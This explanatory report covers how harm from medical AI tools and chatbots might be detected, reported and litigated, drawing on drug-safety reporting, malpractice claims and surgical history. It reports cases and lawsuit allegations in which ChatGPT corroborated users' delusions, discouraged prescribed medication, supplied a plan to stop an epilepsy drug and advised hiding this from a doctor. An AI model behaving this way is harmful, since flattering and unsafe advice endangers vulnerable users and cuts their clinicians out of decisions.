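*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine and cocaine. He slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT-4o. In the transcript, it tells him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness. They have better evidence that the chatbot contributed to his refusal of an antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, because it discouraged him from taking the medication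 and he cited its advice when he refused.

The illness of a Danish man in his twenties is harder to explain by other causes. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness, and he did not use drugs, though he was under stress from his studies and from illness in the family. He gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged these beliefs. He and his doctors think he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, though they can't know this.

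The man told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about this. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the conversations only after that.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a British case in which the parents of a 13-year-old girl with delusions and hallucinations confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot. The chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The messages began three months before she came to hospital, but she also had a fever and cold symptoms, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness as well.

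Larger searches are only beginning. Danish researchers who reviewed psychiatric notes found 38 patients whose chatbot use had apparently harmed them, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The search could find only patients whose clinicians had written about chatbots, and the Danish man's case shows how easily chatbot use can go unrecorded.

Cases like these can't show how much psychosis chatbots cause. About 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness for the first time in a typical year. Among 800 million users of a chatbot, that would be around 200,000 people a year even if the chatbot harmed nobody, and some of them would have talked to it about their delusions. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but that doesn't show how many have those signs because of a chatbot. UCSF's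 *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* also raises the possibility that chatbots make some people who would have become ill anyway do so sooner or more severely.

### Judging a chatbot case like a drug case

Most of the questions doctors use to judge a suspected drug reaction also make sense for a chatbot. The table applies six of them to the bromide case and to Ms A.

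| Question | Bromide case | Ms A |
|---|---|---|
| Had earlier reports established this harm? | For bromide, yes; for a chatbot's advice, no | No |
| Did the harm follow the exposure? | Yes, by the patient's account | Yes, according to the chat log |
| Did it fade when the exposure stopped? | Yes, but this implicates the bromide, not the chatbot | Yes, but she also took antipsychotics and stopped the stimulant |
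| Did it return with a new exposure? | The patient was not exposed again; the chatbot suggested bromide again | Yes, but with a new version, the stimulant and too little sleep |
| Could something else have caused it? | Not the poisoning, but he could have got the idea elsewhere | Yes, the stimulant or lack of sleep |
| Is there objective evidence? | A blood test, but no transcript | A chat log, and doctors observed the delusions |

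A chatbot transcript can be better evidence than a typical drug report. Patients forget which pills they took and when, and the FAERS reports Heckmann and colleagues studied almost never gave treatment dates. Ms A's psychiatrists could read the chatbot's replies word for word, including the warnings she had ignored.

But a transcript of one conversation may not cover the whole exposure. Shah and Morrin could not rule out that their patient had used another chat to tell ChatGPT to be so supportive. A transcript also omits the chatbot's hidden instructions and may not identify its exact version.

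Re-entering a patient's messages can show whether the model still produces the same reply, but not whether that reply made the patient ill. The test also requires the original version of the model, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, four months before Shah and Morrin published their case. Their patient later entered one of his prompts into a different language model and got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor or other health professional. A safer answer was evidently possible, but one prompt is too few to compare the two models.

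### Where to send a report

A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient can report it to one national regulator. Where to report harm from an AI tool depends on how the law classifies the tool, who made it and how serious the harm was.

| Channel | What it takes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's Adverse Event Monitoring System | Harms from products the FDA regulates, including AI devices | General chatbots and many assistants for clinicians |
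| EU medical device law | Serious incidents, which manufacturers must report | Software that is not legally a device |
| EU AI Act's duty on the most capable general models | Serious incidents, including serious harm to one person's health | Less capable models, and harms that the developer never hears about |
| California and New York laws on frontier models | Catastrophes, and some other dangerous failures | Ordinary bad advice that harms one person |
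| AI Incident Database | Harms from any AI product | Cases that nobody has made public |
| The developer's own channel | Complaints about its own products | Other companies' products |

The FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System in March 2026 and publishes its reports in real time, whereas Babic and colleagues found that the agency updated MAUDE only every three months. The faster system does little for chatbots, because a product's legal status depends largely on its maker's intended use. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, the company pointed to terms stating that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, although millions of people use them for that purpose.

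European device manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days, and sooner if it involves a death or a serious threat to public health. They must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, which could reveal a doubling of missed cancers if the manufacturer counted them. For general chatbots, the AI Act has since August 2025 required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The bromide poisoning would probably qualify if it happened in Europe today. But the developer may never learn that a user went to hospital, and doctors don't have to report such cases to the developer.

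California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours and also focuses on the most serious dangers. From July 2027, a separate California law will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how often they failed to refer users who needed help.

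The AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can add to, lists five reports under its entry for the bromide poisoning. All are published accounts of one man's illness, so counting reports as cases would give the wrong total. The database is a good record of striking cases, but it can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, and a minor failure that affects thousands of people may never be written about.

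### Pooling many small reports

In 2025, Jessica Dai, Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed *aggregated individual reporting* as a way to find these less newsworthy failures. People who have used a particular AI system report their experiences to one place, and analysts look for patterns as the reports accumulate. As with the Yellow Card, no single report has to prove anything. Unlike an incident database, the reports all concern one product, so analysts can compare those from different groups of its users.

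Suppose a company is introducing a new version of its chatbot, and the old and new versions each handle half of all health conversations. Twenty people report dangerous advice about medicines, and 16 of them had used the new version. If the two versions were equally dangerous and their users equally likely to report, 16 or more of the 20 reports would involve the new version only about once in 170 times. As with the proportional reporting ratio, the analyst doesn't need to know what share of harms people report, but publicity about the update could still distort the result.

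Comparing reports across versions requires knowing which version each person used and how many conversations each version handled. Users can't supply this information, but the developer has it. Analysts who check the reports every day also need a statistical method designed for repeated checks, or chance alone will eventually produce a false alarm.

To be useful to a later investigator, a report about an AI tool should contain:

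- the date and time of the conversation, and the product's name
- the exact version, or a conversation number that lets the developer look it up
- the full transcript, with any uploaded files, saved instructions and earlier chats that the tool could draw on
- what the person did because of the answer, and when
- the outcome, with test results or a clinician's findings where they exist
- other possible causes, such as illness, drugs or lack of sleep
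- the result of any retest, with the version, the wording and the number of attempts
- who is reporting, how to contact them, and whether they have reported the case elsewhere.

The bromide report described the outcome in detail but lacked the transcript and the chatbot's version. Ms A's doctors had both, along with a good record of the other possible causes. Few patients will want to send a regulator or a company their full conversations, which may include diary entries or messages about their grief for a relative. Dunlop had to promise British doctors confidentiality before asking for their yellow cards, and anyone collecting transcripts would need to promise patients at least as much confidentiality.

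## What malpractice claims teach, and how slowly

A voluntary report contains only what the sender knows and chooses to write down. A patient who sues can find out much more, because American courts can make doctors, hospitals and software companies hand over records and answer questions under oath. Some of medicine's most detailed accounts of how care goes wrong come from malpractice claims, but they usually appear years after the injury.

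### What a claim file contains

To win a malpractice claim, a patient has to show that a clinician's care fell below the *standard of care*, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances, and that this caused an injury. Lawyers for both sides obtain the medical records, question the staff under oath and pay experts to reconstruct what happened. The clinician's insurer keeps all of this in a file. Once the claim is settled, decided in court or dropped, it becomes a *closed claim*, and researchers may be able to study the file.

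For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers, which took an average of 1.6 hours per file. The reviewers attributed 63% of the injuries to medical error, and found no injury in 3% of the claims. Patients received payment for 73% of the injuries that involved an error, but also for 28% of those that didn't. Because payment is an unreliable sign of error, researchers have to read the files to judge whether care went wrong.

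Reviewers can disagree even when they have the whole file. When a second doctor reread a tenth of the files, the two reviewers' agreement on whether there had been an error, corrected for chance, was 0.80 out of 1 for surgery but only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. Claims about AI may often be harder to judge for this reason, since many of the tools help with diagnosis.

### How anaesthesiologists used closed claims

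In the early 1980s, anaesthesiologists were 3% of insured doctors in the United States but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries, and their insurance premiums were soaring. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes how the society's president, Ellison Pierce, responded in 1984 by starting several safety programmes, including a study of closed malpractice claims. Nobody had good national data on what was injuring patients. Serious injuries were so rare that even a group of hospitals would have seen few of them, but insurers already had files on cases from all over the country.

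Volunteer anaesthesiologists visited the insurers' offices and filled in a standard form for each claim, recording the patient's condition, the sequence of events, the injury and the quality of care. The project's staff checked the forms and stored them without the names of patients, doctors, hospitals or insurers. By 1999 the database held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

In 14 of the first 900 claims, a young, healthy patient's heart had suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia, a pattern that individual doctors had little chance of seeing. The staff had responded properly, but six patients died and the other eight had permanent brain damage. The researchers suspected that the anaesthetic had blocked the nerves that keep blood vessels tight, so chest compressions could not push enough blood to the brain. They advised giving adrenaline early, and later reports from other doctors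 supported this.

The most common serious problem was breathing failure. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) found it in 522 of 1,541 claims, or 34%, and 85% of those patients died or had brain damage. In 196 cases the patient had clearly received too little air, but reviewers could not identify the exact cause. In 94 the anaesthesiologist put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe, and in 87 the tube was difficult to insert.

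The claims also showed why doctors had not noticed misplaced tubes in time. The usual check was to listen to the patient's chest. In 48% of the gullet cases where anaesthesiologists had recorded doing this, they had wrongly concluded that the tube was in the windpipe. A capnograph is a better check, because it measures carbon dioxide in the air coming out of the tube, and the stomach produces very little. A pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin to measure oxygen in the blood, can warn that a patient is getting too little air, whatever the cause.

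For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), reviewers judged whether such devices could have prevented the injuries in 1,175 claims from 17 insurers. They had enough information to judge 1,097 claims and thought that extra monitoring could have prevented the injuries in 31.5% of them (about 346). For 93% of those, an oximeter and a capnograph together might have been enough. The injuries judged preventable were more severe than the others, with a median severity of death, and cost insurers 11 times as much.

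The reviewers knew how each case had ended, so they could easily have overestimated how much an alarm would have helped. Still, Cheney writes that the claims provided the only substantial national data available when the society added oxygen and carbon dioxide monitoring to its standards.

### How much of the improvement came from the claims?

Death and brain damage accounted for 56% of anaesthesia claims in the 1970s and 31% in the early 1990s. The share could have fallen this much even if no deaths were avoided. For example, if 56 of every 100 claims are for death or brain damage, and claims for lesser injuries rise from 44 to 125 while nothing else changes, the share falls to 31%. Researchers can't rule this out using the database, because it doesn't contain the number of anaesthetics given.

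Other evidence suggests that anaesthesia did become safer. Premiums fell substantially after the mid-1980s, and insurers would hardly have allowed that if they were still paying for as many severe injuries. The mix of claims also changed as one would expect if the monitors were working. Claims for patients getting too little air became less common, as did claims for breathing tubes placed in the gullet, though to a lesser extent. Claims for tubes that were difficult to insert, which monitoring would do little to prevent, stayed about the same.

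Randomised trials have not found the same benefit. Cochrane's *Does monitoring oxygen level with a pulse oximeter during and after surgery* reviewed trials with 22,992 patients. Oximeters helped staff detect and reduce low oxygen, but in the one trial of general surgery, 10% of patients with an oximeter and 9.4% of those without had complications afterwards. Deaths in hospital were equal. The trials were large enough to detect a useful reduction in common complications, but not a reduction in deaths, which are rare. If oximeters prevent one death in every 10,000 operations, a trial with about 11,500 patients in each group would have, on average, only about one fewer death in the oximeter group. The trials also did not test capnographs.

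Even if monitoring prevented most of the deaths, the claims study was only partly responsible. Anaesthesiologists had been using both devices since the mid-1980s, and Cheney accepts that the society might have written the standards without the claims data. The study identified what was killing patients and strengthened the case for monitoring, but nobody can say how many lives it saved.

Researchers had to collect new data to calculate a rate. In many claims involving children, they could not tell why the heart had stopped, so in 1994 the project helped to set up a register of cardiac arrests in children under anaesthesia. Within a few years, 63 hospitals and other institutions had reported nearly 300 arrests during more than a million anaesthetics, or 2.7 per 10,000.

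### Injuries that never become claims

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) studied how often negligence leads to a claim by matching the records of about 31,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Reviewers identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, eight of whom had filed a claim. After adjusting for how they had sampled patients, the researchers estimated that 1.53% of negligent injuries led to a claim. By the same formula as for missing drug reports, about 200 people would have to suffer negligent injuries for there to be a 95% chance of at least one claim.

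Many of the claims that patients did file had little to do with negligence. According to *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, the reviewers in New York found no evidence of a medical injury in 26 of 51 claims. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, wrote it to criticise the study. Studdert and colleagues found that only 3% of claims involved no injury, perhaps partly because their reviewers could read the insurers' files as well as the medical records.

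Patients are also more likely to sue over severe injuries. In Studdert and colleagues' sample, 80% of the claims involved death or a significant or major disability. If a chatbot's bad advice leaves thousands of people in unnecessary pain for a week, few of them will call a lawyer.

Claims in that sample closed an average of five years after the injury, with a median of four. Patients took an average of two years to file, and resolving the claims took another three. Researchers then had to collect enough similar claims to find a pattern. *Postoperative Opioid-induced Respiratory Depression* (2015), which looked for patients whose painkillers had slowed their breathing after surgery, used claims from events between 1990 and 2009. The most recent of those events were more than five years old when the findings appeared. An AI tool with a new version every 90 days would go through about 20 versions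 in five years.

Settlements are often secret, too. At the University of Texas, 110 of 124 settlements restricted what the patient could disclose, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice nondisclosure terms can vary*. *Use of nondisclosure agreements in medical malpractice settlements* reports that some barred patients from telling regulators, a practice the university has since stopped. These clauses need not prevent a study like the anaesthesiologists', because the insurer still has the file and can let researchers read it if they leave out the names. But other patients, doctors and journalists may never hear about the case.

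### Does the threat of a lawsuit make care safer?

There is only weak evidence that lawsuits also improve care by making doctors more careful. *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine* cites a 2020 review by Michelle Mello and colleagues, who found no significant link between a higher risk of liability and better care.

*What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability* compared surgery for broken shoulders in states with different levels of liability pressure. In states with less pressure, each percentage-point increase in surgery was associated with a 0.32-point rise in successful treatment, but also a 0.21-point rise in deaths. Surgeons who worried less about lawsuits may have operated on frailer patients.

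High premiums gave anaesthesiologists a reason to act, and they learned what to change from the claim files. Most doctors who are sued learn about only their own case, and may settle it without finding out whether others have made the same mistake. The deterrence studies may not apply to AI developers, because a developer that loses an expensive case can change its product for every user at once.

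### Who is liable when AI contributes to an injury

A patient injured after a clinician used an AI tool might sue several parties, who hold different parts of the evidence.

| Party | What the patient might allege | What its records could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Followed a wrong answer or ignored a right one | What the clinician saw, decided and did |
| Hospital | Chose an unsuitable tool, or failed to check it or train staff | The tool's settings, documents and contracts |
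| Developer | Sold a defective product or failed to warn of its limits | The model's version, test results and earlier complaints |

Courts have set few precedents for claims involving AI tools. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court considered a wrongful-death case involving software that screened people for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, developers could protect themselves with a similar clause, and patients would have less reason to sue them. Lawyers can still ask a court to make a company that isn't being sued produce documents, but they are less likely to examine a product's design closely when its maker is not a defendant.

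Some courts may be moving the other way. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts across the country were finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. The laws would instead hold responsible the product's developers and vendors, along with any hospital or insurer that required doctors to use it. The association also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. Its position is unsurprising because it represents doctors, but its argument is reasonable, since a doctor may have no way of knowing that a tool based its treatment recommendation on incomplete laboratory results.

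Such laws would also affect what people learn from claims. More suits would depend on the developer's own tests and the complaints it received, which a case against a doctor might never uncover. Doctors less afraid of being sued might be more willing to report the AI errors they see. But a doctor fully protected from suits would have less reason to check the tool's answers.

### When the radiologist disagrees with the AI

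Johns Hopkins researchers found that people consistently regarded doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

The same article describes experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. Mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a scan, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. When an AI tool had flagged the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient. In a second case, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer that killed the patient, and 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. In both cases, jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also missed the problem. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong also made them less likely to rule against the radiologist.

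The error rate matters because a lawsuit presents a very unusual sample of the AI's warnings. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 scans, ten of which show a bleed. It catches nine of the bleeds but also flags 99 of the 990 clear scans. Only 9 of its 108 warnings are correct, so a radiologist who dismissed them all would be right 11 times out of 12. But nobody sues over a dismissed false alarm, so the jury hears about one of the nine correct warnings.

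Radiologists who expect juries to side with the AI may order further scans even when they are confident it is wrong. Bernstein's team found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the legal risk, though radiologists may not have the time.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice

People who consult a chatbot at home often have no doctor to sue, so the developer is the natural defendant. Several such suits reached the courts in 2026. None of the allegations below has been proved.

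In May the family of Sam Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI over his fatal overdose. They allege that on the day of the overdose ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports that the family also says earlier versions sometimes refused to answer questions about drug use, while GPT-4o gave more direct guidance. If so, an update made such advice more likely.

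Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, and that he soon needed hospital treatment for his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

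The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued on 27 October. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that Wan had epilepsy and by 2025 was sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week, in Chinese. ChatGPT allegedly told her that some doctors tolerated "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the New York Times they had never heard the term.

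EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes the complaint in more detail. Wan was taking 400 mg of lamotrigine a day, which she feared was affecting her speech before job interviews. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o gave her a plan on 16 January to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days, advised her not to tell her doctor at an appointment on 29 January, and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A test after her death found 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre of blood, below the laboratory's usual range of 3 to 14.

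The timing and the blood test support the parents' claim that stopping the drug contributed to Wan's death, but they don't prove it. Roughly 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy die suddenly each year, including some who take their medication. Wan had also begun having seizures almost daily in about 2021, when her drugs became less effective. The plan wasn't obviously too fast, since the drug's label recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks. The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT helped her stop the drug without medical supervision and hide this from the one person who could have intervened.

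The complaint accuses OpenAI of negligence and of selling a defective product. It also alleges that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

### "An older version"

OpenAI called Wan's death heartbreaking and said she had used an older version of ChatGPT, which is no longer available. It added that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help (吕, 2026, *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问*). OpenAI responded similarly in the Nelson case, according to Particle.news' *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen’s Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health*. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after Wan died and the day before anyone found her.

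The reply doesn't prevent a court from awarding damages for what GPT-4o did. It could even help the parents, because California generally allows plaintiffs in strict product-liability cases to cite a later improvement as evidence that a safer design was possible.

But Wan's parents also want the court to order changes to ChatGPT's safeguards. Courts usually make such orders to prevent future harm, so the parents may have to show that the current version has the same fault. Their evidence, however, comes from a version that the public can no longer use. If their case takes the average three years, it will end in late 2029. By then, OpenAI could say that today's version is no longer available either.

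A verdict about GPT-4o would therefore reveal little about the newest model unless someone also tested that model. OpenAI's statement about urgent situations doesn't answer the main allegation, because Wan's parents are complaining mostly about advice. In the scripted conversations that Keeman and Keeman tested, GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice.

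An outside tester could investigate this in an afternoon by asking the current version of the chatbot many times, in Chinese, for a plan to stop lamotrigine. But the test would not reproduce a long relationship with a chatbot the user regards as a friend. An expert would need Wan's own conversations to attempt that.

### Learning from claims sooner

Companies and regulators can act on a case before it closes. The complaint in Wan's case became public about eight months after her death, and it described the alleged failure in enough detail for OpenAI and its competitors to test their own models. It is only one side's account, but regulators investigate drug reports based on much less information.

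Checking the account depends on what the developer has kept. A developer can withdraw a model from the public without deleting it, and a court could order the company to let experts run a stored copy. The experts would also need the hidden instructions, the safeguards and anything the chatbot had stored about the user. Parties must normally preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but a developer may not know that a user has been harmed. In Studdert and colleagues' sample, the median claim came about a year after the injury, so a developer that deleted its records after 12 months would lose the evidence for roughly half of claims with similar timing.

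Keeping conversations for longer puts users' privacy at greater risk. Someone who sends 1,500 messages a week produces 78,000 a year, many of them private, and most users will never sue anyone. Developers could instead store the models and their instructions for years and let users save their own transcripts. That would protect privacy better, but investigators would not have the conversation if the patient had deleted it or died without leaving access to it.

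Insurers could pool claims about AI as they did for anaesthesia, but we can learn little from what they have published so far. *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report from Beazley, which insures digital health companies. In Beazley's healthcare claims over the past decade, medical negligence was the most frequent and most severe cause of loss, and improper supervision came second. These categories are too broad to identify a failure mode, and the ranking doesn't separate claims that involved AI from those that didn't. Beazley also has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need more cover.

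According to the report, one injury involving AI can lead to claims under four types of insurance policy: medical liability, cyber, technology errors and general liability. If different insurers issued those policies, a pooled database could count one patient four times, or split the evidence so that no single file shows what happened. Insurers would need a shared case number and a form that records the tool, its version, what it advised and whether anyone followed the advice. They could fill in most of the form when a claim arrives, instead of waiting for the claim to close, which takes three years on average.

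Large AI companies may pay claims themselves, leaving insurers with no record of them. The American Medical Association's proposal for compulsory insurance could therefore help researchers as well as patients. It would also let insurers charge more for tools with a bad record, and high premiums first led anaesthesiologists to study their claims.

Legislators could limit secret settlements without banning them. Stanford Law School's *SLS Professor Questions Secrecy of Some Medical Malpractice Settlements* reports that Mello and a co-author find it hard to justify stopping patients from describing what happened, as long as the patients don't identify the doctor or hospital. They are more willing to let the parties negotiate other secrecy terms. Sage, Harding and Thomas (2016), in *Resolving Malpractice Claims after Tort Reform*, also call for limits on such agreements. In a chatbot case, a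 settlement could keep the payment and the patient's name secret but let the family publish the dangerous advice, the date and the version that gave it. Other developers could then test their models for the same failure.

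## Professional norms, training and peer review

Reading about a harm in a journal or a court file may not change how a doctor practises. Doctors learn to act on such knowledge mainly through other people. Colleagues discuss deaths, senior doctors supervise junior ones, and hospitals decide who may perform which operation. The resulting habits can take years to form, but many continue after the product that prompted them is no longer used.

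### Where doctors learn when to stop

Most hospitals that train surgeons hold regular *morbidity and mortality conferences*, where doctors discuss patients who died or had complications, and colleagues ask what the doctors could have done differently. A database might record only that a patient bled during an operation. At the conference, the surgeon might explain that she spent twenty minutes looking for an artery, and an older colleague might say that he would have stopped after ten, or would have refused to operate on someone so frail.

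American state laws generally keep peer review discussions out of malpractice suits. This lets doctors speak more freely, but other hospitals seldom hear what they learned. Doctors also avoid discussing some of the hardest cases. In 2003 Edgar Pierluissi and colleagues reported on conferences at four American teaching hospitals. An error had harmed the patient in 42% of the surgical cases presented, but in only 18% of the internal medicine cases.

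Other practices preserve different kinds of knowledge:

| Practice | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Supervised training | What normal progress looks like, and when to ask for help |
| Credentialing (a hospital's decision on what each doctor may do) | How much experience a doctor needs before working alone |
| Checklists | Steps that people forget under pressure |
| Guidelines | Which patients should have a treatment, and which should not |
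| Informed consent | Which risks a patient should hear about before agreeing |

A hospital can adopt any of these practices on paper without much changing. When eight hospitals around the world introduced the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, according to a 2009 study. When 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced checklists, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that many of the Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt.

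### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

In 1987, surgeons in France began removing gallbladders through small cuts, guided by a camera. *Surgical societies seek control of the “laparoscopic revolution”* (Tang, 2021) traces much of the American enthusiasm for the operation to a congress in October 1989, where two surgeons showed videos of it and announced training courses, which soon filled up. By 1993, surgeons were using this method for at least 80% of gallbladder removals in the United States and Canada.

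To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon cuts the small duct that connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. When surgeons began doing this by keyhole surgery, the camera gave them a flat picture from an unfamiliar angle and they could no longer feel the tissue with their hands, so some cut the main duct by mistake. *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives* reports that bile duct injuries occurred in fewer than 0.2% of open operations, but in 0.5% to 1.5% of keyhole operations in the early 1990s. An audit of one state found that surgeons repaired almost three times as many bile ducts in 1992 as in 1988. Part of that increase may have come from surgeons operating on more people, including some with milder disease.

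The risk of injuring a bile duct during keyhole gallbladder removal was highest in a surgeon's first operations. Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied 55 members of the Southern Surgeons Club, who had performed 8,839 of these operations and injured 15 bile ducts. About 90% of the injuries came within a surgeon's first 30 cases, which made up at most 1,650 operations, or less than a fifth of the total. Moore and Bennett estimated that the chance of an injury was 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17% in the fiftieth. Fifteen injuries are too few for precise estimates, but experience was the only predictor of injury they found.

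Thirteen surgeons caused all 15 injuries, so the other 42 had no injury of their own to learn from. A surgeon with a 1% risk per operation would have a 74% chance of getting through 30 operations without injuring a patient. Many surgeons could therefore have believed their training was good enough.

An editorial in March 1990, five months after the congress, warned that surgeons without adequate training would cause catastrophic complications. The American College of Surgeons advised that only surgeons qualified to perform the open operation should attempt the new one. A society of keyhole surgeons said that short courses without supervised practice were not enough. But most surgeons at the time learned the operation on courses of one to three days and then performed it without supervision. Gibbs and Auerbach, in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, attribute the boom largely to market forces.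 New York State's health department issued guidelines on credentialing only after several patients had died.

Better training seemed to help. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a Japanese study that followed two groups of eight surgeons. One group performed ten operations under supervision, and the other had only two observed training sessions. Over the next 21 months, the first group reported major complications in 0.5% of operations and the second in 2%. The study was small, and the surgeons reported their own complications. By the late 1990s, American trainees were typically performing more than 50 of these operations before they qualified.

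Practice alone didn't eliminate bile duct injuries in keyhole gallbladder surgery. In a Belgian survey, the rate fell from 1.3% in a surgeon's first 50 cases to 0.35% afterwards, but some surgeons injured a duct after more than 100 operations, usually because they misread what they saw. In 1995 Steven Strasberg and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that surgeons now call the *critical view of safety*. Before cutting anything, the surgeon clears away enough tissue to see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. If the surgeon can't get that view, it is safer to switch to an open operation or remove only part of the gallbladder.

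The College's 1990 advice has become harder to follow. Surgeons now remove most gallbladders by keyhole surgery, so trainees get much less practice at the open operation they may have to perform in an emergency.

A new tool can also make an old harm more common again. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* notes evidence that surgeons now get past the learning curve for keyhole gallbladder removal by the end of their training. But in a 2023 comparison of Medicare patients, Stanley Kalata and colleagues found bile duct injuries needing surgical repair in 0.7% of robot-assisted operations and 0.2% of ordinary keyhole ones.

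### The IDEAL framework

Surgeons did not need a regulator's approval to offer the keyhole operation, as a company does to sell a new drug. In 2009 an international group of surgeons and researchers proposed in *The Lancet* that new operations should go through stages of their own. They called the framework IDEAL, after its five stages:

1. Idea: a surgeon tries the operation on one or a few patients and reports the result, good or bad.
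2. Development: a few surgeons refine it on a small number of patients and record every change they make.
3. Exploration: more surgeons take it up, pool their results and measure how much practice they need.
4. Assessment: researchers compare it with the existing treatment, in a randomised trial if possible.
5. Long-term study: a register follows patients to find rare and late harms.

Pooling results at the exploration stage could have revealed the learning curve for keyhole gallbladder surgery before most surgeons adopted it. But IDEAL is voluntary, and a surgeon who expects to lose patients to a competitor has a strong reason to skip stages.

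The framework also assumes that surgeons will settle on a stable technique before the trial begins. AI tools may never reach a stable version. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early tests of AI in clinics, partly addresses this. It recommends that researchers report each change they made to the tool during the study, when and why they made it, and whether the results changed afterwards.

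### The 17-year lag

Doctors often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The figure usually comes from a 2000 paper by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren. In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) checked 135 recent articles that cited the 2000 paper and found that 77 used it for the 17-year figure.

The paper gives much weaker support than that suggests. The 17 years is an average from earlier studies, which defined the move into practice in different ways. Balas and Boren's own estimate was 15.6 years from the publication of an important study until doctors used its findings in half of the cases where they applied. They based this on nine areas of medicine, where use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. With a target of 25% instead of 50%, the same method would have given about eight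 years.

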